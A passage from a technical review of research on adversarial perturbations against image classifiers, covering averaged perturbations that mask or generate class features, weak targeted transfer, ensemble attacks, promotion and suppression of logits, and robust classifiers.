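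The researchers selected these examples, and for targeted attacks they report neither a recognition test nor a success rate, although they measured both for masking. We therefore don't know how many pairs of classes show the effect, or whether the averaged perturbation makes a test model classify the image as "tiger". The lead of 5 logits applies to each source model's own perturbation, and the average of those perturbations may produce a smaller lead on any network.

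The pictures show the photograph with the enlarged perturbation added. The photograph already contains a cat's face and body, so a change of colour and a few darker stripes make it look much more like the target class.

The orange may come from a colour cast and have little to do with tigers. Menn and colleagues correct the colour cast in untargeted perturbations but describe no such correction for targeted ones. An orange cast could change both the fur and the eyes, although it would not strengthen the stripes. A simple control would be to attack the same photograph with a white animal as the target. If the orange disappeared, it would be much more likely to be a tiger feature.

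Interpreting the green patch below the hen's head as a feature of a cock also seems generous. The researchers did not list the features of a cock in advance, and since cocks are colourful birds, almost any bright colour could count as one. A better test would show people the perturbation without the photograph and ask them to pick the target class from a list, as in the masking experiment.

### Digit shapes in untargeted attacks

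On MNIST, other classes appeared in the perturbations even though the attacks were untargeted. In the averaged perturbations for a handwritten 1, Menn and colleagues saw a blurred 4 with BIM and a clear 7 with Carlini-Wagner, and they count both as generation.

The untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack gives some reason to expect this. It reduces the correct class's lead over the strongest other class, which it can do by raising the other class as well as by lowering the correct one. The network's scores therefore determine the attack's target class. MNIST has only nine wrong classes for each digit, and the 100 source models share one design, so their attacks on a given digit probably often push towards the same class. Adding a bar at the top is also enough to turn a 1 into a 7, and a new stroke is easy to see on a plain background.

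ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image, and networks agree less about them. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reports that when an untargeted perturbation from VGG-16 fooled two networks, both gave the same wrong label in 13% to 43% of cases. That is far more than chance would produce among 1,000 classes, but the labels still differed in most cases. If attacks on different networks also push towards different classes, averaging the perturbations would dilute the features of each class but preserve the negative of the original object. This may partly explain why masking dominates the untargeted results on photographs.

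The MNIST shapes are again examples, and the preprint doesn't give a count of how many of the perturbations contain a second digit.

### Why the researchers chose similar classes

Menn and colleagues picked pairs of similar classes so that perturbations for different networks would make roughly the same change. A hen, for example, mainly needs a larger crest to look like a cock. But there are many ways to turn a car into a snake, and they argue that if the perturbation for each network does it differently, the features tend to cancel when the perturbations are averaged. In 2022 they gave the same explanation for turning a car into a plane or a cat into a car. Masking avoids this problem because the object is in the same place for every network.

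"Cancel" may be too strong a word. Suppose there are $K$ equally good ways to add a snake, that they don't overlap, and that each of $m$ networks picks one at random. The average then contains every snake at about $1/K$ of its original strength. Noise that differs independently between networks shrinks to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the visibility of each snake relative to the noise changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1/K}{1/\sqrt{m}} = \frac{\sqrt{m}}{K}$$

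For 270 networks, $\sqrt{m}$ is about 16. With four ways to add a snake, each one would be about four times as clear against the noise as in a single perturbation, and with 100 ways, each would be about a sixth as clear. This calculation is not from either preprint, and it leaves out the confusion of seeing several faint snakes at once. But it suggests that there would have to be more than about 16 ways to add a snake for the features to be hidden, which is plausible if the snake can lie anywhere in the photograph and at any angle.

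This also suggests that similarity between classes may matter less than whether the new feature has an obvious place, as a crest does on the head and stripes do on fur. A lemon and a baseball are very different things, but their outlines are similar, so a baseball's stitching would have an obvious place on a lemon. If averaged perturbations showed stitching there, the fixed position would probably matter more than similarity of meaning, and if they didn't, similarity of meaning would look more important.

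The explanation also assumes that each network's perturbation contains a recognisable snake, which neither preprint checks. Averaging over many noisy copies on a single network could test this, because that network's perturbations would probably have similar features each time. However, the checkerboard patterns that appeared when the researchers averaged this way could obscure the result. If no network's perturbation contained a snake, there would be nothing to cancel, and the attack would be working through patterns that people can't recognise.

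### What weak transfer shows

Both preprints link the many possible changes to the poor transfer of targeted attacks. This weak transfer is well documented. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that untargeted attacks generally transferred significantly better than targeted ones. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* is more useful for testing the explanation, because it used target classes picked by hand to be far in meaning from the true class. It used 100 photographs and five networks. The table shows how often a network that was not used to compute the perturbation gave the target label. Perturbation size is the root mean square change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

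| Perturbation computed on | Method | Size | Other network gives the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Many steps | 0.09 | 0–4% |
| One network | Many steps, larger change | 0.12 | 0–5% |
| Four networks jointly | Many steps | 0.12 | 11–46% |
| Four networks jointly | One step | 0.12 | 0–1% |

For comparison, untargeted perturbations of size 0.09 from one network fooled the other networks on 61% to 95% of the photographs.

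The variety of changes can't fully explain these results. If one network's perturbation adds a snake on the left and another's adds one on the right, the average may be a blur. But each network should still recognise the other's snake, because networks learn to recognise snakes in many positions. Transfer rates below 5% suggest that the other networks mostly don't respond to the added pattern as a snake. The perturbations therefore probably differ in more than the position of a feature that all the networks recognise.

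The joint attack shows that dissimilar classes do have something in common across networks. The larger perturbation doesn't explain the attack's success, since single-network perturbations of the same size still failed. Related network designs explain some of the success. Three of the five networks were ResNets, so whenever one was the test network, the other two were among the four source networks. Success rates were 38% to 46% on the ResNets, 24% on VGG-16 and 11% on GoogLeNet.

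The one-step joint attack failed because it took only a single step, so its failure is not evidence for cancellation, even though the attack follows the combined gradient of four networks. A single step computed on one network reached the target only about 1% of the time, even on that same network. The researchers examined a two-dimensional slice of possible images around one photograph and found that each network assigned at most 21 of the 1,000 labels across the whole slice. A straight line from the photograph will therefore seldom reach a particular target.

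Perturbations that work on many photographs also point to differences between network designs. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) computed targeted universal perturbations, which are single patterns meant to push any image towards the target class. These perturbations transferred poorly between networks in general but reasonably well between VGG-16 and VGG-19, whose perturbations were also more strongly correlated. Since each pattern is the same for every photograph, the differences can't come merely from each network's perturbation exploiting a different spot in a particular scene.

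### Attacks that stop too early

Some of the weak transfer occurred because researchers often stopped the attacks after a few steps, before they reached their best transfer. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that simple targeted attacks can transfer surprisingly well if they run for longer.

The choice of loss also matters. Many targeted attacks minimise cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the target's probability $p_t$. Its slope with respect to the target logit $Z_t$ is

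$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z_t} = -(1-p_t)$$

The slope is −0.5 when the target has a probability of 50%, but only −0.001 at 99.9%. Once the source model is confident in the wrong answer, raising the target logit further barely reduces the loss. Zhao and colleagues instead used the negative of the target logit as the loss. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024) points out that the slope of this loss is always −1. This loss improves transfer when the attack runs for longer, for example 300 steps.

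*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the target logit and its lead over the other classes during the attack. With cross-entropy, both rose quickly in the first few steps. With the logit loss, both kept rising, and the perturbations transferred much better from ResNet-50 to VGG-16. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) accordingly says that researchers had overestimated how hard targeted transfer is.

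Other methods also raise the targeted transfer rate. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) used a generative method and reached 47.07% from a VGG-19 to a ResNet-50. It reports a 771% improvement over the best attack that optimises each image separately, which implies a rate of about 5% for that attack. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) substantially improved transfer by using source networks with some training against small perturbations.

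The generation effect may also be subtle because the Carlini-Wagner attack in the preprints penalises large perturbations and stops rewarding a higher tiger logit once its lead reaches 5. Each perturbation may therefore contain little more than it needs to fool its own source model. An attack that kept raising the target logit might add more of the features that other networks respond to, though people may or may not recognise those features.

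To help test this, researchers could run such an attack on a photograph of a car, with snake as the target, and average the results over the same 270 networks. If a snake appeared, early stopping would be a better explanation than cancellation.

### One perturbation for up to 64 networks

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, took the joint approach much further. Their preprint first appeared in November 2024, and they revised it in December 2025. They optimised one perturbation against up to 64 networks at once by minimising the average loss:

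$$\min_x \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} L\big(f_i(x),\,t\big) \quad\text{with every pixel value within } \epsilon \text{ of the original}$$

$T$ is the number of source networks, $f_i$ is one of them and $t$ is the target class. The researchers took 100 photographs at random and used five targets (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), with an epsilon of 8/255, or about 0.03. They then tried the perturbations on seven other networks. They fitted the success rate with a simple rule:

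$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

Under this rule, every doubling of the number of networks adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so going from 32 to 64 networks helps as much as going from one to two. The fit is fairly good, with typical errors of 5 to 6 points (calculated from the mean squared errors in the preprint). With only a few source networks, the result depended a lot on which ones the researchers drew. The rule must break down before the success rate reaches 100%. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues had to reduce epsilon to 2/255 to see the trend, because the success rate would otherwise have reached 100% too easily.

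The researchers' strongest attack method succeeded 58% to 79% of the time with car as the target and 62% to 77% with ship, on three of the test networks. The earlier joint attack on four networks succeeded 11% to 46% of the time, with perturbations about four times as large. The comparison is rough because the networks, photographs and targets all differ. ImageNet also has several classes of cat and many of bird, and the researchers don't explain in the preprint how they matched their five targets to these classes. If any of several classes counted as a success, the task would be easier.

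Liu and colleagues also report that the perturbations look more like the target as the number of networks grows. They judged this by eye from examples, so this evidence has the same weakness as that from the tiger and the cock. The clearest pictures come from a run with all 64 networks at an epsilon of 64/255, where the researchers point out fur for cats, tyres for cars, cargo for ships, antlers for deer and feathers for birds. Changes of that size, a quarter of the full brightness range, are plainly visible, and the researchers regard the task as closer to generating an image than to hiding a perturbation.

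The researchers did not choose targets that resembled the photographs, so many of the changes must have been between dissimilar classes, such as from car to snake. Recognisable features still appeared. This counts against reading the cancellation explanation to mean that dissimilar classes rule out the generation effect, at least when the attack optimises one perturbation for all the networks together.

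Transfer and recognisability both increased with the number of networks, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the two are closely related. But adding networks could increase both without either causing the other. To show that the visible features cause the transfer, researchers would have to remove only those features from a perturbation and measure how far the success rate fell.

### Gradient conflict and joint optimisation

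Simply adding up the gradients of many networks did not work well. Liu and colleagues first looked at MI-FGSM, a version of BIM in which each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. They measured the size of the combined gradient after 10 steps, using one to 30 networks. The gradient shrank as they added networks and eventually fell to about zero, at which point, they say, the attack stops completely. They call this gradient conflict and conjecture that it occurs because the gradients of ordinary networks have no clear meaning and point in random directions.

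Random directions can explain only part of the drop. The average of 30 unrelated gradients of equal length would still be about 18% as long as one of them, since $1/\sqrt{30} \approx 0.18$. For the average to get close to zero, the gradients must either oppose one another or become small themselves. We would also expect a combined gradient of zero at a minimum of the joint loss, so the attack may have settled on a poor compromise where no small change lowers that loss. A small gradient alone shouldn't stop MI-FGSM, because it uses only the sign of each value and takes steps of fixed size. It matters more whether the combined direction still lowers the loss for many of the networks.

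The standstill did not occur with methods that reduce the variation between the networks' gradients, or with methods that favour changes on which the gradients agree. Their success rates followed the logarithmic rule. MI-FGSM did worse but still improved as the number of networks grew, so the conflict does not remove all the benefit of adding networks.

In contrast to both approaches, Menn and colleagues run each attack to the end on its own network before averaging the perturbations. To see why this matters, suppose a snake could go on the left or the right of a photograph, and each network's snake score depends on whichever side has the stronger snake. Networks A and B respond slightly more to the left, so that side starts 0.05 ahead, while in network C the right side starts 0.05 ahead. Each attack can add a total of 1.

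- **Separate attacks:** A and B each lead to a full snake on the left, and C leads to one on the right. The average has a strength of 0.67 on the left and 0.33 on the right.
- **Joint attack:** Suppose the first step adds 0.2 on the left and 0.1 on the right. For C, the left side now counts for 0.20 and the right side for 0.15, so C's gradient switches to the left. The remaining 0.7 all goes there, and the final strengths are 0.9 and 0.1.

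In the joint attack, all the networks respond to the same partly changed image, so an early majority can make the other networks' gradients switch sides. With only A and C, the first step would add equal amounts to both sides, and neither gradient would switch. The result would be two half-strength snakes, the same as from averaging.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, as networks are drawn at random from a large population, the joint solution approaches the ideal one at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$, the same rate at which averaging reduces independent noise. The proof assumes that the attack converges on a single best image, which is doubtful if a snake could go equally well in many places. Separately, the researchers acknowledge that their networks are not strictly independent, because all of them were trained on ImageNet.

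The two procedures also support different conclusions. Averaging combines the perturbations that ordinary attacks produce, so a crest in the average probably came from features already present in many of them. Joint optimisation searches for changes that work on all the networks, and it could create antlers that no single-network perturbation contains. The pictures from Liu and colleagues are therefore better evidence that many networks respond to the same visible features than that ordinary targeted perturbations contain them.

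Researchers could narrow this gap by running both procedures on the same networks, photographs and targets, then calculating the cosine similarity between the joint perturbation and each single-network perturbation. A value well above chance would mean that ordinary attacks already contain part of the joint pattern. A recognition test could then show whether that part includes the antlers.

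## Suppression and promotion within one perturbation

A targeted attack can make a model predict a chosen wrong class by lowering the true class's logit, raising the target class's logit, or both. Attacks that use the usual loss functions do both. An untargeted attack also raises the logits of some wrong classes while lowering that of the true class. Masking and generation may therefore occur together in one perturbation, although Menn and colleagues mostly describe each in its own kind of attack.

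### Which logits the loss raises and lowers

The targeted version of BIM minimises cross-entropy. The probability $p_j$ of each class is $e^{Z_j}$ divided by the sum of these terms over all classes, so the loss for target class $t$ is

$$L = -\log p_t = -Z_t + \log\sum_j e^{Z_j}$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to $Z_j$ is $p_j$. The direction that lowers the loss fastest is therefore

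$$-\nabla L = \nabla Z_t - \sum_j p_j\,\nabla Z_j$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the image. The first term raises the target logit. The second lowers an average of all the logits in which each class counts in proportion to its probability. On a clean photograph the true class usually has most of the probability, so at first the attack mainly lowers the true logit.

An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true class $y$ instead:

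$$\nabla L = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla Z_y + \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,\nabla Z_j$$

This lowers the true class's logit and raises each rival class's logit in proportion to that rival's probability. The table shows the weights for a photograph of a Japanese spaniel, using invented probabilities.

| Class | Probability | Weight in an untargeted step | Weight in a targeted step towards bullfrog |
|---|---|---|---|
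| Japanese spaniel (true class) | 0.90 | −0.10 | −0.90 |
| Papillon | 0.06 | +0.06 | −0.06 |
| Pekinese | 0.03 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| Bullfrog | 0.01 | +0.01 | +0.99 |

The weights in each step add up to zero, so the loss puts as much weight on raising logits as on lowering them. The untargeted step lowers one class's logit and spreads the upward weight over several others, while the targeted step raises only one. The untargeted weights are small, but this doesn't matter for BIM, which keeps only the sign of the gradient.

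The targeted Carlini-Wagner loss raises the target logit and lowers only the strongest other logit, with equal weight. The strongest other class is the true one at first, but another may overtake it. The loss that Zhao and colleagues used to improve transfer is just the negative target logit, so it has no term that lowers another class. Averaging the perturbations from both losses for the same photographs could show whether masking in targeted attacks comes from that term.

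Weighting the target and true logits equally doesn't necessarily change them equally. Suppose their gradients are orthogonal and the target's is twice as long. A small step along their difference then raises the target logit four times as much as it lowers the true one. If two classes share features, those features appear in both gradients and largely cancel in the difference. This may partly explain why an attack from hen to cock mainly changes the crest.

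### Why averaging may favour masking

Averaging may dilute the features of rival classes, as noted earlier, because untargeted attacks on different networks can raise different rivals. The gradients show how strong this effect could be. If each perturbation roughly follows $\nabla Z_r - \nabla Z_y$ for a single rival $r$, the average over many networks follows

$$-\overline{\nabla Z_y} + \sum_r f_r\,\overline{\nabla Z_r}$$

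Bars denote means over the relevant networks, and $f_r$ is the share of networks whose attack raises rival $r$. If the attack raises the most common rival on 20% of the networks, that rival's term has a fifth of the weight of the term that lowers the true class. A targeted attack raises the same class on every network, so both terms have full weight.

This reasoning is not from either preprint, and it treats a whole attack as one step. Menn and colleagues could test it with their existing perturbations by sorting the 270 networks by the wrong label each attack produced and averaging the perturbations within each group. If the explanation is right, features of the rival class should be clearer in the group averages than in the overall average.

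It also implies that an averaged targeted perturbation should contain some masking. Menn and colleagues said in the 2022 preprint that masking appears in both targeted and untargeted attacks, but in the 2023 preprint that it usually occurs in untargeted ones. The gradients support the earlier statement, but neither preprint measures masking in targeted perturbations.

Masking may also be hard to see in the published pictures of targeted attacks, because a redder crest is easier to notice than a slight fading of the rest of the bird. Calculating whether the perturbation tends to darken the object's bright pixels would avoid this problem.

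### Removing the perturbation one cell at a time

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, measured how different parts of a targeted perturbation affect the two logits. They examined 5,000 adversarial examples from ImageNet, using four attacks and two networks (a ResNet-101 and Inception v3). They divided each image into cells of 13 by 13 pixels, which gives 529 cells for an image of 299 by 299. Then they removed the perturbation from one cell at a time, left it in place everywhere else, and recorded how the logits changed:

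$$d_{0,i} = \max\{Z_y(x'-\delta_i) - Z_y(x'),\;\xi\}$$

$$d_{t,i} = \max\{Z_t(x') - Z_t(x'-\delta_i),\;\xi\}$$

Here $x'$ is the adversarial example and $\delta_i$ is the perturbation in cell $i$. The first quantity is how far the true logit recovers without that cell's perturbation, and the second is how far the target logit falls. The small positive constant $\xi$ replaces any negative value. Their sum is the cell's sensitivity score, and the logarithm of their ratio is the promotion-suppression ratio:

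$$r_i = \log_2\frac{d_{t,i}}{d_{0,i}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the cell raises the target logit more than twice as much as it lowers the true logit, and Xu and colleagues call it promotion-dominated. A cell is suppression-dominated if its ratio is below −1 and balanced if its ratio is between the two thresholds. For example, if removing a cell's perturbation lowers the target logit by 0.4 and raises the true logit by 0.1, the ratio is 2 and the cell is promotion-dominated.

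The ratio can exaggerate the role of unimportant cells. Suppose a cell raises the target logit by only 0.01 and also slightly raises the true logit, which works against the attack. The true-class value then becomes $\xi$. If $\xi$ is 0.0001, the ratio is about 6.6, so the cell looks strongly promoting. The researchers' pictures probably exclude most such cells, because they show only the top 70% of cells by sensitivity. Removing one cell at a time can also miss the importance of two cells that have the same effect, because the attack may still work well when only one of them is removed.

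The method shows that a single perturbation can both suppress the original class and promote the target. In a Carlini-Wagner attack that made a network label a badger as a computer, most cells mainly promoted the target. Promotion can dominate even though the loss gives the two logits equal weight at first, as the example with gradients of unequal length shows.

In another Carlini-Wagner attack, from Japanese spaniel to bullfrog, the suppressing cells lay on the spaniel's face and the promoting cells in a different area, which the researchers describe as the bullfrog's face. When they attacked the same photograph with acoustic guitar and desktop computer as targets, the location of the promoting cells changed with the target. This is good evidence that promotion depends on the target class and isn't just a side effect of perturbing the dog's image.

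Perturbing a single area can also both suppress the original class and promote the target. In attacks on several photographs of bald eagles with hen as the target, balanced cells appeared on the parts most important for recognising the eagle. Eagles and hens have similar bodies, so changing the same pixels could plausibly lower the network's score for eagle and raise its score for hen.

In a photograph of a hamster and a cup, the attack suppressed the hamster and promoted the cup. Promoting the cup differs from the generation effect because the attack strengthened the evidence for an object already in the photograph.

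The pictures show that one perturbation can do both, but not how often this happens, because Xu and colleagues do not report how many of the cells in the 5,000 examples fall into each category.

Suppression and promotion also differ from masking and generation, because the ratio measures changes in logits, while masking and generation concern visible structure. For example, a cell can lower the spaniel logit with speckle that looks nothing like a negative of the spaniel's face. Researchers could test for a connection by averaging perturbations from many networks, finding the cells that suppress the true class on test models, and checking whether those cells lower the object's contrast more than the others do.

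### Attacks that concentrate their changes

Two of the four attacks were iterative FGSM (BIM under its other name) and Carlini-Wagner. The other two add a term to the Carlini-Wagner approach that discourages changes across the whole image. The elastic-net attack (EAD) penalises both the squared Euclidean length of the perturbation and the sum of its absolute values:

$$\lambda_1\|\delta\|_2^2 + \lambda_2\sum_i|\delta_i|$$

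The squared penalty on a very small change is almost zero, so using it alone leaves many tiny changes in place. The absolute-value penalty is the same per unit of change, however small the change is, so the attack drops pixel changes that contribute little.

The structured attack (Str) applies this idea to whole cells. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced it with a penalty equal to the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the cells' perturbations. One step of the algorithm shortens every cell's perturbation by the same amount, or sets it to zero if it is already shorter than that, so only cells that help the attack enough keep their changes.

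The surviving cells sometimes seem to show features of the target, even with a single network. In an attack from ostrich to unicycle, the researchers judged that the altered area matched a unicycle's frame. In an attack on a handwritten 4, the strongest changes lay on the strokes of the target digit, a 3. These are selected examples, and the unicycle picture shows how strongly each cell changed, so it is a rather coarse basis for recognising a frame.

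In 2019 the researchers also tested how much of each perturbation an attack needs. They kept the most sensitive cells, which accounted for about 70% of the total sensitivity, and ran the attack again on those cells only. The table gives the averages for ResNet-101. Evenness, calculated here from the published averages, is the mean absolute change divided by the root mean square change. It would be 1 if every pixel value changed by the same amount.

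| Attack | Pixel values changed | Euclidean length | Evenness | Values changed in the restricted attack | Length in the restricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 266,031 | 2.63 | 0.83 | 61,055 | 1.87 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 268,117 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 21,103 | 0.73 |
| EAD | 66,584 | 1.52 | 0.05 | 20,147 | 1.23 |
| Str | 30,823 | 1.25 | 0.19 | 18,744 | 1.13 |

The restricted Carlini-Wagner attack changed about 8% as many values as the unrestricted one, but it still succeeded every time with a perturbation of almost the same length. The restricted iterative FGSM attack succeeded 96.7% of the time. Most of the changes in an ordinary perturbation are therefore unnecessary if the attack can adjust the rest.

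That adjustment matters a lot. In 2018, Xu and colleagues instead deleted the smallest changes from finished Carlini-Wagner perturbations until they were as sparse as those from Str, and only 6.7% of the adversarial examples still worked. So the faint changes contribute to the attack that contains them, even though a different attack could work without them.

Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, say that earlier attacks of this kind, including Str, either had low success rates or did not always produce structured perturbations. Their attack uses overlapping windows and a penalty that approaches a fixed amount for each window it alters, however small the change.

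### Class activation maps and the interpretability score

To locate the evidence for each class, Xu and colleagues used class activation maps. The last convolutional layer of a network such as Inception v3 produces many small maps, each of which shows how strongly one pattern is present in different parts of the image. The network averages each map into a single number and computes every logit as a weighted sum of these numbers. Applying the same weights before averaging gives the class activation map:

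$$F_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_k^c\,A_k(u,v)$$

$A_k$ is the map for pattern $k$, $w_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$, and $u$ and $v$ give the position. High values mark the areas that contribute most to the class's logit. In Inception v3 the map is only 8 by 8, so researchers enlarge it to fit the photograph.

Xu and colleagues found that the attack weakened the map for badger and strengthened the map for computer. The average of a class's map equals its logit, apart from a constant, so any attack that lowers the badger logit and raises the computer logit must shift the averages of the two maps in the same directions. Where each map changes is therefore more informative than whether it rises or falls overall.

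The interpretability score measures how much of the perturbation lies in the area that the map marks as important:

$$IS(\delta) = \frac{\|B\circ\delta\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

$B$ is 1 at the marked pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\circ$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. In the 2019 study, $B$ marks the 30% of pixels with the highest map values. The score is 1 if the whole perturbation lies in the marked pixels and 0 if none of it does.

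Even a perturbation unrelated to the map scores above 0. If it has the same strength everywhere, 30% of its squared length lies in the marked area, so its score is $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55. Concentrating the changes in random places would not raise the average score above this value.

In the 2018 study, scores averaged over 500 ImageNet examples were 0.65 for Carlini-Wagner and 0.77 for Str. If the researchers marked 30% of the pixels there too, the marked area held roughly 42% and 59% of the perturbation's squared length. Both shares exceed 30%, but most of the Carlini-Wagner perturbation still lay outside the marked area. If they marked 50%, an evenly spread perturbation would score 0.71, and the Carlini-Wagner score would fall below that baseline.

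In 2019, Str scored highest and iterative FGSM lowest, with Carlini-Wagner and EAD in between. The ranking was the same for the true-class map on the original photograph and the target-class map on the adversarial example. Two other methods of locating the evidence, GradCAM++ and RISE, gave similar results.

Iterative FGSM scores lowest because its sign steps spread the changes over the whole image. Its perturbation is the most even in the table above, which should put its score close to the 0.55 baseline. Its per-cell strength also had the weakest correlation with sensitivity. But concentration alone doesn't explain the ranking, since EAD's perturbations are more concentrated than Str's and still score lower. Str is apparently better at placing its changes in the marked areas.

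The score ignores the sign and shape of the changes. Speckle confined to a spaniel's face would score as high as a perfect negative of that face. A high score therefore supports the idea that perturbations act on the areas a network uses, but not the idea that they contain recognisable features.

A further experiment suggests that a targeted attack needs more than the area important for the true class. The researchers confined a Str attack from flatworm to knot to the 30% of pixels that mattered most for flatworm. The perturbation's greatest Euclidean length in any cell rose from 0.25 to 1.2. Having fewer pixels available probably isn't the main reason, because attacks confined to the most sensitive cells did not need a similar increase in length. The attack seems to have needed other pixels to promote the knot class, although the researchers report this comparison for only one photograph.

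### Suppression and promotion in hidden units

Each channel in a convolutional layer is a hidden unit that responds to some pattern in the image. Xu and colleagues used network dissection to identify these patterns in a ResNet-152. This method compares the areas where a unit responds most strongly with hand-labelled areas for colours, textures, parts, objects and scenes. It divides the overlap by the combined area, and a unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the result exceeds 0.04. That threshold is fairly low, so a unit named "lamp" may respond to many other things.

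The researchers then ran untargeted attacks and measured how much each unit's active area changed. In most comparisons, the most affected units matched human concepts significantly better than randomly chosen units did. The connection was stronger in deeper layers, where more units match objects and parts.

Two targeted attacks showed promotion and suppression in the same network. When one changed the predicted class from table lamp to studio couch, deep units for lamps responded less and units for sofas responded more. When the other changed it from airliner to seashore, units for aeroplanes responded less and units for beaches responded more, while an early unit for blue responded to both images. Blue fits both the sky and the sea, so changing that unit's response would have done little to help the attack.

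Switching off ten of the affected units that matched concepts also made the network harder to fool. Accuracy under a 10-step attack rose from 41.7% to 60.1%, whereas switching off ten random units lowered it slightly to 40.5%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 78.2% to 75.9%. The gain under attack suggests that the attack works partly through these units, but the paper does not specify whether the attack was recomputed after they were switched off. An attacker who knew about the change might find a way around it.

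A larger problem is that a unit may not be detecting the object it is named after. A rise in a sofa unit's activation would support the generation effect only if the unit had detected something like a sofa in the perturbation. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017) had already found reasons to doubt this in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*. They made 500,000 targeted adversarial images by attacking AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 together, with the ten least likely classes as targets for each photograph. For each unit, they compared the real and adversarial images that activated it most.

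One VGG-16 unit that responded to bird heads in real photographs did not respond to actual birds in adversarial images. It responded instead to various other objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds. More generally, the better a unit seemed to represent an object or part in real photographs, the more closely its response to adversarial images followed the target class rather than the visible content. Dong and colleagues conclude that such units respond to recurring patches that help to distinguish classes, and do not truly detect objects or parts.

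Menn and colleagues could argue that the perturbations contained bird heads too faint for people to see in a single image. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because Dong and colleagues didn't average perturbations for the same photograph across many networks. The unit's loss of response to real birds is harder to explain in terms of visible features. People could still see the birds plainly after the perturbation, so the unit's response must depend on details that matter much less to people.

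The last convolutional layer as a whole showed both effects. Dong and colleagues measured the distance from each adversarial image to real images of its original class, relative to the usual distance within that class. This ratio averaged 1.07 to 1.34 across the three networks, so the images had moved away from their original class. Their distance to images of the target class was 0.73 to 0.80 of the usual distance between the two classes, so they were closer to the target class than images of the original class usually are.

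Dong and colleagues then trained the networks on adversarial images, with an extra penalty when the last convolutional layer responded differently to the original and altered versions. After this training, the first ratio was 0.98 to 0.99, and units responded much more consistently to the objects actually present. Accuracy on clean photographs fell by about 2 to 5 percentage points.

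## Robust classifiers and readable targeted perturbations

Menn and colleagues averaged 2,700 perturbations to make a tiger's features clear in a targeted attack. Such averaging may be unnecessary with a robust classifier, because a targeted attack on just one such network can produce an image that looks like a picture of the chosen class.

### Adversarial training and its effect on perturbations

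Most robust classifiers come from adversarial training. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images as they are. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the most damaging small change to each image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the training images. An attack such as PGD approximates the inner maximum for each batch of images. The limit can apply to the change in each pixel value or to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

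In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) compared the loss gradients of ordinary and robust networks after only clipping and rescaling them. The ordinary gradients looked like noise, while the robust ones followed edges and other visible features of the object. They then used PGD to maximize the loss without a target class, under a large limit on the size of the perturbation. The altered photograph looked like a noisy version of the original for ordinary networks, but often looked like a different class for robust ones.

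Most of these perturbations were far larger than the ones in training.

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel value, in training | Same, in the pictures | Euclidean length, in training | Same, in the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.125 | 0.314 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet, sorted into broad classes | 0.005 | 0.25 | 1 | 40 |

The largest change allowed per pixel value was 0.25, which is plainly visible. The joint attack on 64 ordinary networks also gave its clearest pictures at this size. The size of the change can't explain why the robust networks' pictures were readable, because the ordinary networks had the same limits. But pictures made at 0.25 reveal less about the perturbations of 0.02 that Menn and colleagues studied. The gradients are more relevant at 0.02, because a very small perturbation mostly follows the gradient at the original image.

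Another class appeared even though these attacks were untargeted, and Menn and colleagues mostly see masking with untargeted attacks. One reason may be that an untargeted attack also raises the logits of rival classes. On a single network, the attack can favor one rival, whose features are then not diluted by averaging over networks.

### Generating images with a robust classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used targeted attacks to generate images in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. Each attack started from a random blurry image and lowered the loss for the target class while staying within a set Euclidean distance of that image. The attacks needed only one robust ResNet-50 per dataset to produce recognisable images of many classes. The researchers showed randomly selected results, which are stronger evidence than the hand-picked tiger and cock. The ImageNet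 network was only 45% accurate, so a network doesn't have to classify well to contain recognisable features.

Some of the resemblance came from the starting images, which the researchers drew from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real images of the target class. This supplied typical colours and a rough layout. However, the researchers also turned photographs of horses into zebras and apples into oranges, and those starting images provided no such help.

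Changing only the classifier is a better test of where the features come from. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, note that the same kind of optimisation on an ordinary network generally gives a grainy version of the original image. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) uses a robust classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. It likewise describes the changes from non-robust classifiers as imperceptible and meaningless. If the search is the same and only the classifier differs, the readable features must depend on the classifier.

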